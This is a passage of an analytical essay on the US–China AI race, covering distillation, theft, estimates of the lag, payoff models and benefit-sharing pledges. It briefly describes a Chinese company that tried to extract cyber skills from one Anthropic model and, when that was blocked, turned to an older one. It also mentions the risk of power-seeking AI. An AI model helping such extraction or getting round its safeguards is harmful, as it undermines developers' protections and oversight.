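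Tian's point that distillation is common does not answer the charge of using fraudulent accounts. But Anthropic cannot tell from its figures how much of China's progress comes from copying, because it knows what Chinese companies asked Claude but not how good their models would have been otherwise. In the February report, DeepSeek, the Chinese company that had most alarmed Americans, accounted for only about 1 per cent of the exchanges. Anthropic says that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models, and uses this claim to defend the export controls it has long supported.

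The leader also has some control over what rivals can copy. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Zhipu first tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, but found the defences too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6. If Anthropic's account of its own defences is accurate, a company that protects its best model can at least make its rivals copy an older one.

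#### Theft

In the best-documented case of theft, a software engineer named Linwei Ding copied confidential Google files while pursuing business in China. The files described the chips, networks and software of the data centres where Google trains AI. Ding founded a Chinese company, which wrote in one document that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform, according to the indictment quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

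In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* said he had stolen the secrets for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. His lawyers replied that prosecutors had not proved their case. In August Judge Vince Chhabria partly agreed. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the trade secret convictions. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". In September Chhabria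 sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison.

The government had presented Ding, an ambitious engineer, as an agent of a national effort, but the evidence did not support that claim. The case should still concern Google, because if a disorganised thief could take more than a thousand files in about a year, a competent intelligence service could presumably take more. Stolen model weights would also be useful much sooner than what Ding took, which was information about how to build the machines. A company needs a great deal of money and many chips to use such information.

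### How far behind is China?

The lag between the leader and its followers is a rough measure of how long a lead lasts. The available estimates compare different things:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Best open-weight and best models overall | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months |
| 80,000 Hours, December 2026 | Best Chinese and best American models | 6.5 months |

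Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single index, on which the gap in its May estimate averaged 8 points. The lag of open models differs from China's lag because Alibaba has kept the weights of some of its strongest models private, while OpenAI and Google have released some open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, so a single average hides differences between skills.

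The longer Chinese lag needs explaining, because China as a whole cannot be further behind than the open-weight models are if the best of them is Chinese, as Kimi K2.6 apparently was in April. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, a score Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Either the lag grew between spring and December, or the estimates differ because of their methods. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could reach nine months as American companies close off access to their models, although Chinese companies dispute that distillation (training on the outputs of other models) explains their gains.

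China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap between the two countries at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. This is consistent with a lag of half a year, because a small improvement in a test score may take months to achieve. American and Chinese commentators can therefore describe the same models as far behind or nearly level.

All these estimates are well below Gwern's limit of two years. They concern today's models, though, and AGI might be harder to copy.

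### How copying changes the incentives

In the payoff model used earlier, a country needed to be at least two-thirds sure of its rival's restraint before it would hold back. Copying changes two of the payoffs. A country that races alone gets a shorter lead, so b might fall from 3 to 2.5. A country that holds back alone can catch up later, so s might rise from 0 to 1. With a still at 4 and c at 2, the threshold becomes

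(2 − 1) / ((4 − 2.5) + (2 − 1)) = 1 / 2.5 = 2/5.

A country that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to hold back would have raced under the old payoffs. It now expects 2.8 from restraint and 2.3 from racing, so it holds back. The change in s lowers the threshold more than the change in b, which alone would lower it only to 4/7.

If copying is so easy that s rises above 2, a country does better by following than by racing, even if it is certain its rival is racing. Gwern described a patient China in roughly this position. American talk about winning would then do little to hurry Beijing, because China could gain more by waiting for the results.

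Copying could also make it self-defeating for the United States to speed up. 80,000 Hours says that Chinese models match American ones about six months later, partly because of American help. If that help includes the models themselves, each American advance helps China make the same advance sooner, and slowing down in the United States would slow China too. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress comes from imitation, which nobody has measured. Anthropic argues that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so a copy may also be more dangerous than the original.

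#### Why copying might still speed up a race

A leader that sees others copying its work has a reason to stop them. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and wants stronger defences against distillation as well as tighter chip controls. If such barriers worked, a lead would last longer and a country that fell behind would be worse off, which would raise the threshold again. Secrecy would also leave Beijing less sure of what the Americans had built.

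A short lead can also seem like a reason to hurry. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so every month counted. Amodei would instead use a lead to develop AI more slowly. This partly answers Gwern, but someone must decide when the lead is large enough to slow down. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody gave her a clear answer. She concludes that in practice they want the largest lead possible. A government with that aim will keep racing however far ahead it gets.

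The follower cannot be sure it will always be able to copy. Suppose China gets 1 if it holds back and can still imitate American AI, but −4 if the United States cuts it off and then dominates it. If the chance of being cut off is 40 per cent, the expected value of s is −1. With b still at 2.5, the threshold returns to two-thirds. Chinese leaders have seen Washington change the rules on chips several times, so they have good reason not to count on continued access.

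Depending on a rival's models carries other risks. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, including one from a user who probably belonged to the Chinese army. The user asked whether a person tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. If a government learns that its army's questions are reaching an American company, it has a security reason to want its own models, whether or not it wants AGI.

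A visible American success might also prompt China to stop waiting and start racing, as in Gwern's fourth premise, much as Hiroshima prompted Stalin. The chance to copy would then only delay the race, and would give China a faster start once it joined.

At present, the calming effect of copying probably outweighs its other effects on Beijing. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders, and there is no public sign that the state has ordered a crash programme to overtake them. But this balance depends on fairly open access to American technology, which American companies are already restricting. As AGI gets closer, they will have more reason to keep their best systems to themselves.

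### Would a self-improving AI leave copiers behind?

Gwern's argument depends on rivals still being able to catch the leader when they start to copy. They might not be able to if AI takes over AI research. If that made progress ten times as fast, a follower six months behind would be five years behind at today's pace, and whatever it copied would be out of date before it finished.

Some ways of copying might also stop working. If the leader used its best system only for its own research, a rival would have no public access to exploit and perhaps no announcement to alert it. Chinese companies could still distil the models on sale, but these might be much weaker.

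Stealing the weights would be different, because the thief would also gain the automated researcher. Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. The main difficulty for this view is the gap in computing power. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly sixteen times as much AI computing power as China. If both countries had the same system, the United States could run about sixteen times as many copies, and China would probably start to fall behind again immediately. China might avoid this if it stole repeatedly, or if extra copies did little to speed up research.

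So far, the lags do not show that copying has become too slow. If AI were speeding up American research so much that China could not keep up by copying, China's lag should keep growing even when its access to chips and models stayed the same. A simpler explanation for the growing lag that Ahmed describes is that American companies are restricting access.

A government that expects to be able to copy AGI can wait for someone else to build it. If Chinese leaders become convinced that AGI will improve itself too quickly to copy, waiting will look like accepting permanent defeat, and they will have a reason to start before the Americans succeed, even if no one yet knows whether the belief is true. American leaders who hold the same belief can reject Gwern's claim that a lead would last only a year or two. But they would still have to say what they intended to do to China with a growing lead,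 and Chinese leaders would be wondering about that too.

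## Can racing be justified even if it makes the rival race?

Someone could accept that American racing will push China into racing and still want the United States to race, if they think a race that the United States helped to start and would probably win is better than the alternatives. This position does not depend on what Beijing wanted beforehand, so evidence about that cannot refute it.

It does depend on several other things, which Mateusz separates into four claims:

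1. AI could in principle give a great power a decisive strategic advantage.
2. Other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to be the first country with that advantage.
3. The United States can build such AI soon enough to justify the cost.
4. Trying to build it is still the best American policy after allowing for how rivals and allies would react.

Supporters and critics of racing mostly argue about the rival's reactions and take the rest for granted. Mateusz also points out that racing should be compared with other American policies, not judged by where the United States stands relative to China at the end. A country can finish an arms race further ahead of its rival and still be worse off than if it had never raced.

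### Buying time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* contains the best-known argument for racing on safety grounds. He expected AI to take over AI research and improve very quickly, and thought developers would need time during that period for alignment, the work of making an AI pursue the goals they intend. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" because the leader could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. A country two years ahead could stop for six months and still be eighteen months ahead, while a country only two weeks ahead would lose its lead. Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to use its lead to set up an international safety regime.

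The model by Armstrong and colleagues described earlier gives Aschenbrenner's argument some support, since teams in it cut safety when they can see a rival close behind. But speeding up widens a lead only if the rival speeds up by less. Suppose the United States is on course to reach AGI a year before China, then speeds up and gets there six months sooner. If China also gains six months, the lead is still a year and everyone has lost half a year of safety research. If China had been in no hurry and now gains a full year, the American lead falls to six months. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore weakest when racing makes the rival race.

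The same reasoning applies if the two countries are already level, because neither has a lead to use and speeding up together would not create one. Lawfare concludes that in this case "they should race less rather than more".

A country can also lengthen its lead by slowing its rival. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says democracies must lead in AI, but describes the present task largely as not wasting an existing advantage in computing power and not making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. This approach would preserve the time available for safety research, but American chip controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to build a chip industry that Washington cannot shut down.

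### Would a shorter race be calmer?

Sarah Kreps defends speed for a different reason in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. From 1945 to 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were similarly unsure of each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten this period. AGI might then make crises less likely, because governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or what damage sanctions would do at home.

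One of Kreps's two key assumptions is that governments and leading companies can see roughly how their rivals are doing, for example from published test results and the size of training runs. Racing makes this less likely, since countries that want to win have reasons to hide their progress. Kreps acknowledges that a country that opens up while its rival stays secretive may be at a disadvantage, and that China might prefer secrecy.

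Her other assumption is that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so hurrying could remove many years of uncertainty. Miles Brundage predicts in the next chapter that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, hurrying would save little time. Even after AGI arrived, governments might also be just as unsure about who was close to superintelligence.

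Even if Kreps is right, her argument gives little support to the racing narrative. She wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than as a secret weapon for whoever builds it first. She argues for completing the transition quickly and openly, whoever is ahead.

### A calculation in favour of racing

Most people who argue about racing never say how likely or how bad they think each outcome is. In July 2024, the pseudonymous writer niplav tried to specify both in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*. The post uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws uncertain quantities at random many times and averages the results. It concerns "transformative AI", roughly equivalent to AGI here, and scores the value of outcomes on a scale where human extinction is 0 and success by a careful international consortium is 1.

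| Who builds it first | Chance of catastrophe | Value if there is no catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, after a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China, after a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China, with the US not racing | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| International consortium | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The last column is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the value that follows. Racing averages 0.754 across the races the United States wins and those China wins. Not competing with China scores 0.722. niplav was surprised that racing came out slightly better.

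niplav also asked what would happen if the United States gave up racing to campaign for the consortium, with China building the technology alone if the campaign failed. A 10 per cent chance of success was not enough to beat racing, but 20 per cent was. The post therefore recommends the campaign if its chance of success is at least 20 per cent, but its own figures put the break-even point between 12 and 13 per cent. This matters because the post's imaginary supporter of racing finds 10 per cent believable and 20 per cent too high.

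#### How easily the answer changes

Racing scores only 0.03 higher than not racing, so small changes to the inputs reverse the result. If China's risk of catastrophe without a race were 11 per cent instead of 15, not racing would score about 0.76 and beat racing. Raising the American risk in a race from 10 to 17 per cent would also reverse the result.

niplav privately thought the danger was much greater than the table suggests. Asked about the figures by a critic, niplav gave a personal estimate of about 60 per cent for catastrophe, mostly in scenarios with a race, and 45 per cent without one, and explained that the post used figures meant for a typical reader. If those two risks apply whoever builds the technology, racing scores about 0.35 and not racing about 0.47. The author of the best-known calculation in favour of racing would thus have reached the opposite answer with the author's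 own beliefs.

Other assumptions favour restraint. The original model is meant to put China a year behind, but it draws the two countries' dates independently from wide ranges, so the United States wins only about 53 per cent of the simulated races. If the United States were certain to win, racing's score would rise to 0.86. After a commenter objected, niplav made China's date depend on the American one and reported almost no change, which suggests that China was still winning many of the races.

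One commenter accused niplav of assuming the conclusion by writing that success in alignment depends mostly on how hard the problem is rather than on human effort. The usual complaint about races, that they reward whoever puts the least effort into safety, depends on effort making a difference. niplav replied that effort did matter in the model, since the consortium's risk is far lower than either country's. The commenter's point still applies to the comparison between racing and not racing, where a few percentage points decide the result.

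The model's most serious omission is a scenario in which the United States slows down and still finishes first, which is the outcome Aschenbrenner hoped for. The model lets the United States only race or give up, even though niplav ranked an American success without a race above an American success after one. Another commenter argued that a country with a large lead and little time left should use the lead to reduce risk instead of going as fast as possible. niplav agreed that a shorter timeline and a wider gap could change the answer.

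The United States could also keep competing while it proposed a consortium, and stop only when China joined. In niplav's model, any chance of success would then make the proposal worthwhile, as long as competing in the meantime did not ruin the negotiations. One commenter argued that competing could even help the negotiations, because China has no incentive to work towards an agreement if it knows the United States will never compete in response.

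### "China will race anyway"

Mateusz finds that supporters of racing seldom say a race would be worth having even if the United States provoked it. They more often say that China will race whatever the United States does, so the United States would gain nothing by holding back.

This would follow only if American behaviour affected neither China's speed nor its care, because a slower and more careful Chinese project would be a gain from restraint. Chinese companies very probably intend to build AGI, but it is not enough that China will build it eventually. Even niplav assumed that if the United States did not race, China would take about four years longer and face a quarter less risk of catastrophe.

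Nobody can observe how China would have behaved if American policy had been different. But if the Chinese state was still not racing in August 2026, after several years of chip controls and speeches about winning, there is little evidence so far that it will race whatever the United States does. Supporters of racing can reasonably answer that China might start later. That possibility is a reason for the United States to maintain the chips, power stations and research teams it would need to speed up quickly, but not a reason to start racing first.

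### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing defeats itself. In Mateusz's summary, the case rests on two assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. If both are true, Chinese leaders will see an American project as a threat to their country's independence and will have reason to race, and perhaps to attack before the Americans finish. Both countries will then be tempted to neglect safety. Even a successful project could concentrate so much power in a few officials and company executives that it destroyed the democracy it was meant to protect.

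It is hard to avoid the argument by rejecting one of the assumptions. If superintelligence brings no decisive advantage, there is much less to gain by winning. If Chinese leaders do not understand its importance, the United States has less reason to hurry and a good reason not to draw their attention to it.

However, the argument that a race risks losing control of AI also assumes that the AI would be hard to control. An AI able to defeat a nuclear power would be dangerous if nobody controlled it, but this does not show how hard controlling it would be. Someone who thinks alignment is easy could accept that superintelligence would be decisive and still consider a race safe enough, at least if war was unlikely.

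#### Losing, fighting or losing control

Rendall and colleagues also discuss three dangers of racing. The first is that the United States might lose. At most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. The United States is currently the favourite because it has many times China's computing power. But provoking China to concentrate its resources would make an American defeat more likely than leaving China to build factories and cheap models.

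War is the second danger. Racing could bring AI into military decisions sooner and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. It might also tempt a country that feared falling behind to automate the launch of its nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan and its chip factories.

Rendall and colleagues are less certain than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack to stop a superintelligence project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the project, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and leaders would be more tempted to attack if they could see a rival's AI improving itself rapidly. A deliberate attack therefore seems unlikely now, but it would become more likely as the technology succeeds,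 which is also when racers expect to benefit.

The third danger, that humans lose control of AI, did not exist in earlier arms races. Racing leaves less time for alignment research, diverts people and money from it, and makes it harder for the two countries to work on it together. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They were not predicting that it would succeed in taking power, and their opinions are a poor substitute for evidence about future systems. But even a modest risk is hard to justify if both countries would suffer the same loss, since winning the race would not protect the winner.

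Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is not even in a country's own interest. They think supporters of racing underestimate its risks, overestimate its benefits and neglect the alternatives, which include international cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. Their argument depends heavily on these alternatives, because racing looks much better compared with surrender to China, as in niplav's main comparison, than with an agreement that both countries might keep. Nobody has yet shown that the two governments could verify such an agreement, and better algorithms may eventually let people build dangerous AI with widely available hardware.

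### Would the leader spend its lead on safety?

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the United States slowing down when its AI is most powerful and its officials are most tempted to use it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would. They say that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to dominate AI and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. They also write that its cost-cutting campaign to dismiss probationary staff in early 2025 affected most of the federal employees working on AI, including those working on safety.

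Companies have not behaved much better under competition. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage reports that companies often give outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months. Better methods may explain some of the change, but companies still regularly release models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do.

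These companies have competed mainly with one another, so their record shows what happens in a close race and is partly consistent with Aschenbrenner's view. The government's record is stronger evidence against that view. When Dario Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, the United States had an opportunity to use some of its lead over China to slow down, but Trump answered that the country was ahead and would stay there.

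A different president might decide otherwise, especially after a serious accident. The argument would be stronger if American leaders said in advance how large a lead would be enough and what they would do once they had it. Without such a commitment, a larger lead makes it possible for them to be cautious but doesn't ensure that they will be.

### Would a lead give lasting power?

A country might accept a large risk to keep its rival from winning if the winner could dominate everyone else permanently, but taking that risk for a few profitable years would be foolish. Gwern expects an American lead over China to last a year, or two at most, and James Fearon doubts that even a much stronger country could escape nuclear retaliation.

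Mateusz adds that a society can be far more powerful than another and still be unable to impose its values on it. The United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq against much weaker opponents. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have stone-age technology and have met most attempts at contact with violence, but no modern state has tried very hard to conquer them. The wars are better evidence because they show how much a country's power is limited by what it is willing to sacrifice. An AI that made conquest possible with little sacrifice would weaken that limit.

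The United States might also win a more ordinary advantage, such as the ability to defeat China in a war but only with heavy losses, or a better bargaining position that still would not let it dictate terms. Mateusz writes that most supporters of racing do not say how such an advantage would spread American values. The two countries could instead end up in a more heavily armed stand-off, having taken the risks of a race without gaining the reward that was meant to justify them.

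A commenter on *China won't win the AI race* disagrees, arguing that gradual economic, military and industrial gains are even more of a reason to race, though a regrettable one, and that countries should try to coordinate their way out of it. Although such gains are worth competing for, a country can recover from losing them, as countries do in other industries, so they cannot justify the same chance of catastrophe as permanent domination could. Because the gains are gradual, a country would also have more time to respond if a rival started to pull ahead.

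### Competing without announcing a race

Trying to stay ahead and announcing a race are separate decisions. The United States did not announce the Manhattan Project, an enormous effort to get ahead. Khrushchev, by contrast, boasted of missiles that Soviet factories were not producing in large numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives British radar as an example of a "race" the Axis powers did not know they were in. The example is imperfect because Germany had its own radar, but Britain did not need to declare a radar race to build one of the best air-defence systems in the world.

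An American government could therefore fund research, build power stations, protect model weights from theft and even keep its chip controls without telling the world that whoever wins AI wins everything and the loser faces permanent domination. It could do this openly, publishing how much computing power the country has and how it tests new models, which would provide some of the openness that Kreps's argument requires. Secrecy can alarm a rival too, as it did when Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing.

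Politicians have reasons to say the United States is in a race with China. Fear of China helps win votes for budgets and against regulation, and a public warning might deter Beijing. But private investors already pay for most American AI, so companies depend less on such speeches than a government program like the Manhattan Project would if it needed public support. To deter Beijing, politicians would instead need to say that the United States will speed up if China does and hold back if China does.

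Some provocations would remain even if Americans stopped talking about a race. China has usually responded to specific American measures, and its leaders would still see the data centres and export controls. After years of hearing Americans talk about winning, they might even find silence suspicious. But chip controls threaten particular Chinese companies, while the claim that the winner takes everything gives Beijing a reason to change its whole approach to AI. Supporters of racing who believe that claim have the most to lose if Chinese leaders come to believe it too.

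## Would a promise to share the benefits weaken the rival's reason to race?

Americans who promise to win the AI race rarely say what China would get if the United States won. Chinese leaders have to guess, and a cautious government will assume that the loser gets nothing or has to obey the winner. If this fear would make China race, Washington could reduce the fear by saying in advance what it would share. In such a benefit-sharing pledge, the leader in AI promises to give others, including rivals, part of the gains or access to the technology.

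A promise to share the benefits should appeal to people who want the United States to stay ahead, because they would give up some of the gains but keep the lead. It would also partly answer Gwern, who asked what a winner would do next and mentioned sharing AGI with China "to buy them off".

### What the loser would get

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes offering China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that the United States will win decisively. Washington would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He thinks they would agree because they would know they had lost. Washington would offer these terms to avoid a stand-off or a last-minute attack on its AI projects.

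China might have to wait some time for its share. In the next chapter, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects the US government to use superintelligence first for defence and to rebuild its armed forces within a few years. Companies would turn to civilian uses "once the initial peril has passed". China would therefore have to give up the race while American military power was growing fastest, and receive most of the benefits afterwards.

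Dario Amodei's plan for sharing the benefits of AI would offer them to China last. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Max Tegmark quotes at length in *The Hopium Wars*, describes an "entente" in which a coalition of democracies would take the lead in AI by moving quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. Its worst adversaries would eventually be so isolated that they would do better to take the same bargain and "give up competing with democracies".

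Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies stay ahead. But 1991 was the year the Soviet Union collapsed, and the Chinese Communist Party has spent decades studying how to avoid a similar collapse. If a coalition that promotes democracy offers China medicine and economic growth, the Party may see the offer as a plan to remove it from power. If Beijing believed it, Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference would address that fear better.

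Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and the source of the "suicide race" argument mentioned earlier, doubts there would be any benefits to share, because he expects companies to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He wants countries to develop "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific goals, and to hold back AGI until its makers can show that it is safe. Each government would adopt such rules for its own protection, as it does for drugs and aircraft, so nobody would depend on a winner's generosity. But a government would have less reason to adopt them if it were confident of controlling AGI or feared that its rival would build it anyway.

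Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also want to avoid having a winner. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop dangerous advances in AI but preserve access to today's safe applications. Verification is central to the proposal because the two countries do not trust each other.

| Proposal | What others would get | Who would get it | In return for |
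|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Non-interference and the peaceful benefits of superintelligence | China and other adversaries, once they had clearly lost | Safety rules and limits on the spread of AI |
| Amodei | The benefits of powerful AI | A growing group of countries, with adversaries last | Supporting the coalition, or at least no longer competing with it |
| Tegmark | AI tools that people can control | Every country | National safety standards and no AGI until it is safe |
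| Scher and colleagues | Continued use of today's safe AI | Countries generally | A verified halt to dangerous development |

China has made promises too. When Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, he offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with developing countries. The open-weight models that Chinese companies release require less trust than a promise, because nobody can take back a file that someone has already downloaded. But none of this shows what Americans would get if China built AGI first.

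### How much would Beijing have to believe?

Suppose years of speeches about winning have convinced Chinese leaders that the United States will race whatever they do. In the payoff model used earlier, p, the probability they assign to American restraint, is then zero. China gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races. A pledge to share the benefits can change this only if it raises s, China's payoff from holding back while the United States races, to at least 2.

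Let the pledge be worth 3 to China if the United States keeps it and 0 if it does not, and let q be the probability, in China's view, that it keeps it. Holding back is then worth 3q on average, so China needs q to be at least 2/3. If Chinese leaders still see some chance of American restraint, the condition is

4p + 3q(1 − p) ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p),

and they can manage with less faith in the pledge:

| Chance China gives to American restraint (p) | Least trust in the pledge that makes restraint worthwhile (q) |
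|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2/3 | 0 |

The harsher the rhetoric, the more credible the pledge has to be. But harsh rhetoric probably makes the pledge less credible, because officials who have convinced Beijing that they are determined to beat it must also convince it that they will share the benefits afterwards. Talk of permanent domination makes it even harder to convince Beijing. If a broken pledge would leave China with −4 instead of 0, and China is sure that the United States will race, q must be at least 6/7.

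A pledge could also stop a rival from racing when reassurance would not. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the model, China gets 5 if it races alone. If China is certain that the Americans will race, it has no chance of racing alone, so it should accept a pledge that it considers two-thirds likely to hold. If it thinks the Americans are only 50% likely to race (p = 1/2), it might be able to race alone, so it would have to be completely certain of the pledge to accept it.

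If the pledge succeeds, China may at first hold back while the United States keeps racing. This is probably safer than both countries racing, because the United States would no longer have to worry about China overtaking it. But the United States would still have to choose to slow down, and a government that wanted the largest possible lead might instead see China's restraint as a chance to get it. A share of the benefits also would not compensate anyone if the United States lost control of its AI.

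### Sharing technology instead of paying

In *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) examined when a leader and a laggard could make a bargain of this kind that neither would want to break. In their model, two states build up knowledge of AI over many rounds. In each round, a state can fund research, which may produce a useful discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. The first state to reach it gains in every later round and the other loses, but neither knows how many discoveries it will take.

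Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. The leader does not have to share anything after the final breakthrough. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, they go back to competing. While the bargain lasts, the leader knows it will be first, the laggard gets new technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is trying out new systems.

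The leader might prefer to pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but the gap between them would then grow. Suppose the leader could safely stop paying once it was ten discoveries ahead, because the laggard would have no hope of catching up. When the gap reached nine, the laggard would expect the payments to end soon and would do better to start racing at once. The leader, expecting this, would stop paying at nine, so the laggard would start racing at eight. By the same reasoning, the deal can unravel all the way back to the start. A single large payment would also fail, because the laggard could take the money and race.

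Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader keeps sharing out of self-interest. Stafford and Trager find that sharing works better than payments when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still a long way off. Payments can work when discoveries come slowly, and in some cases only payments work.

For the bargain to work, the gap must sometimes also be neither too small nor too large, which the paper calls the Goldilocks effect. A laggard that is close behind has a good chance of winning, so it keeps racing. If it is far behind, the leader has little to fear from a race and keeps its discoveries to itself. In one example, the bargain works only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. With a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race, and with a gap of three or more, the leader stops sharing. The effect appears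 when ordinary AI is valuable enough that even a laggard with no hope of winning would keep doing research. If ordinary AI is worth less, a distant laggard may drop out without a deal.

Raising the stakes can make this bargain easier, provided the leader is worried that it might lose. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing in the same example from 4 per round to 1, the deal failed at every gap, because the leader no longer feared losing enough to share anything. An American government convinced that it will win therefore has less reason to offer China anything.

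The bargain also depends on AGI being some way off. In the example, the leader has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery in each round and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough, so the breakthrough takes 25 rounds on average. The laggard accepts a distant defeat in exchange for benefits now. If it expected the breakthrough in the next round or two, it would have little time to enjoy the benefits before it lost. Such a deal is therefore harder to get if AGI is expected within a year or two, even though people who predict this have more reason to want one.

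Stafford and Trager found that deals were still possible in some cases without perfect monitoring. They tried one version in which the laggard could do research in secret, and another in which the leader could hide its discoveries and shared one at fixed intervals. Both versions allowed some deals. They argue that large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that outsiders would probably notice.

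It is harder to imagine China accepting the laggard's role. The model requires the laggard to do no research in the area that leads to transformative AI, although Stafford and Trager suggest that a real agreement could permit related work. Beijing wants to depend less on foreign technology, and several Chinese companies want to build AGI themselves. The model's result is more useful as advice on timing, since it suggests Washington should share the benefits while China can still threaten to compete.

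### What Atoms for Peace achieved

Amodei compares his offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations in December 1953. Eisenhower wanted the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, to hand over some of their uranium to an international agency, which would store it and supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, but the United States and other suppliers provided most of the help directly to other countries, and the agency never became the large uranium bank Eisenhower had described.

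The programme spread some knowledge useful for making weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. Stafford and Trager cite several statistical studies suggesting that countries given civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons.

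They are more impressed by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which turned the offer into a bargain. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that nuclear powers should not pass weapons to others. Countries without the bomb, some of which could have built one within a decade, objected to a treaty that required them to give up something for nothing. The final text therefore promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 of a large increase in the number of nuclear powers. Today about 40 countries could make the weapons, but only nine have them.

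It is unclear how much of this success was due to shared technology. The historian Dane Swango argues that the United States did not regard the treaty as a trade and was willing to help some countries that stayed outside it. Many countries also had American or Soviet protection, which reduced their need for a bomb. But after the Indian explosion, most major suppliers began requiring recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, and Rebecca Davis Gibbons found that the prospect of help persuaded some to join the NPT. One of the studies that linked civilian help to weapons also found that NPT members were less likely to start a weapons programme, so help seems to have worked better when it came with conditions.

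The precedent's main weakness as evidence about China is that it concerns the wrong countries. In the NPT, the Soviet Union was one of the powers making the offer. The United States was not using reactors to persuade its chief rival to give up the bomb, and their arms race continued throughout. The American arsenal grew from roughly 1,200 warheads in 1953 to over 18,000 in 1960, while Atoms for Peace was under way. The Baruch Plan did ask Moscow to stop, but Stalin distrusted it. Atoms for Peace is therefore better evidence that a pledge could discourage smaller countries from building dangerous AI than that it would keep China out of a race.

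### Would the winner keep its word?

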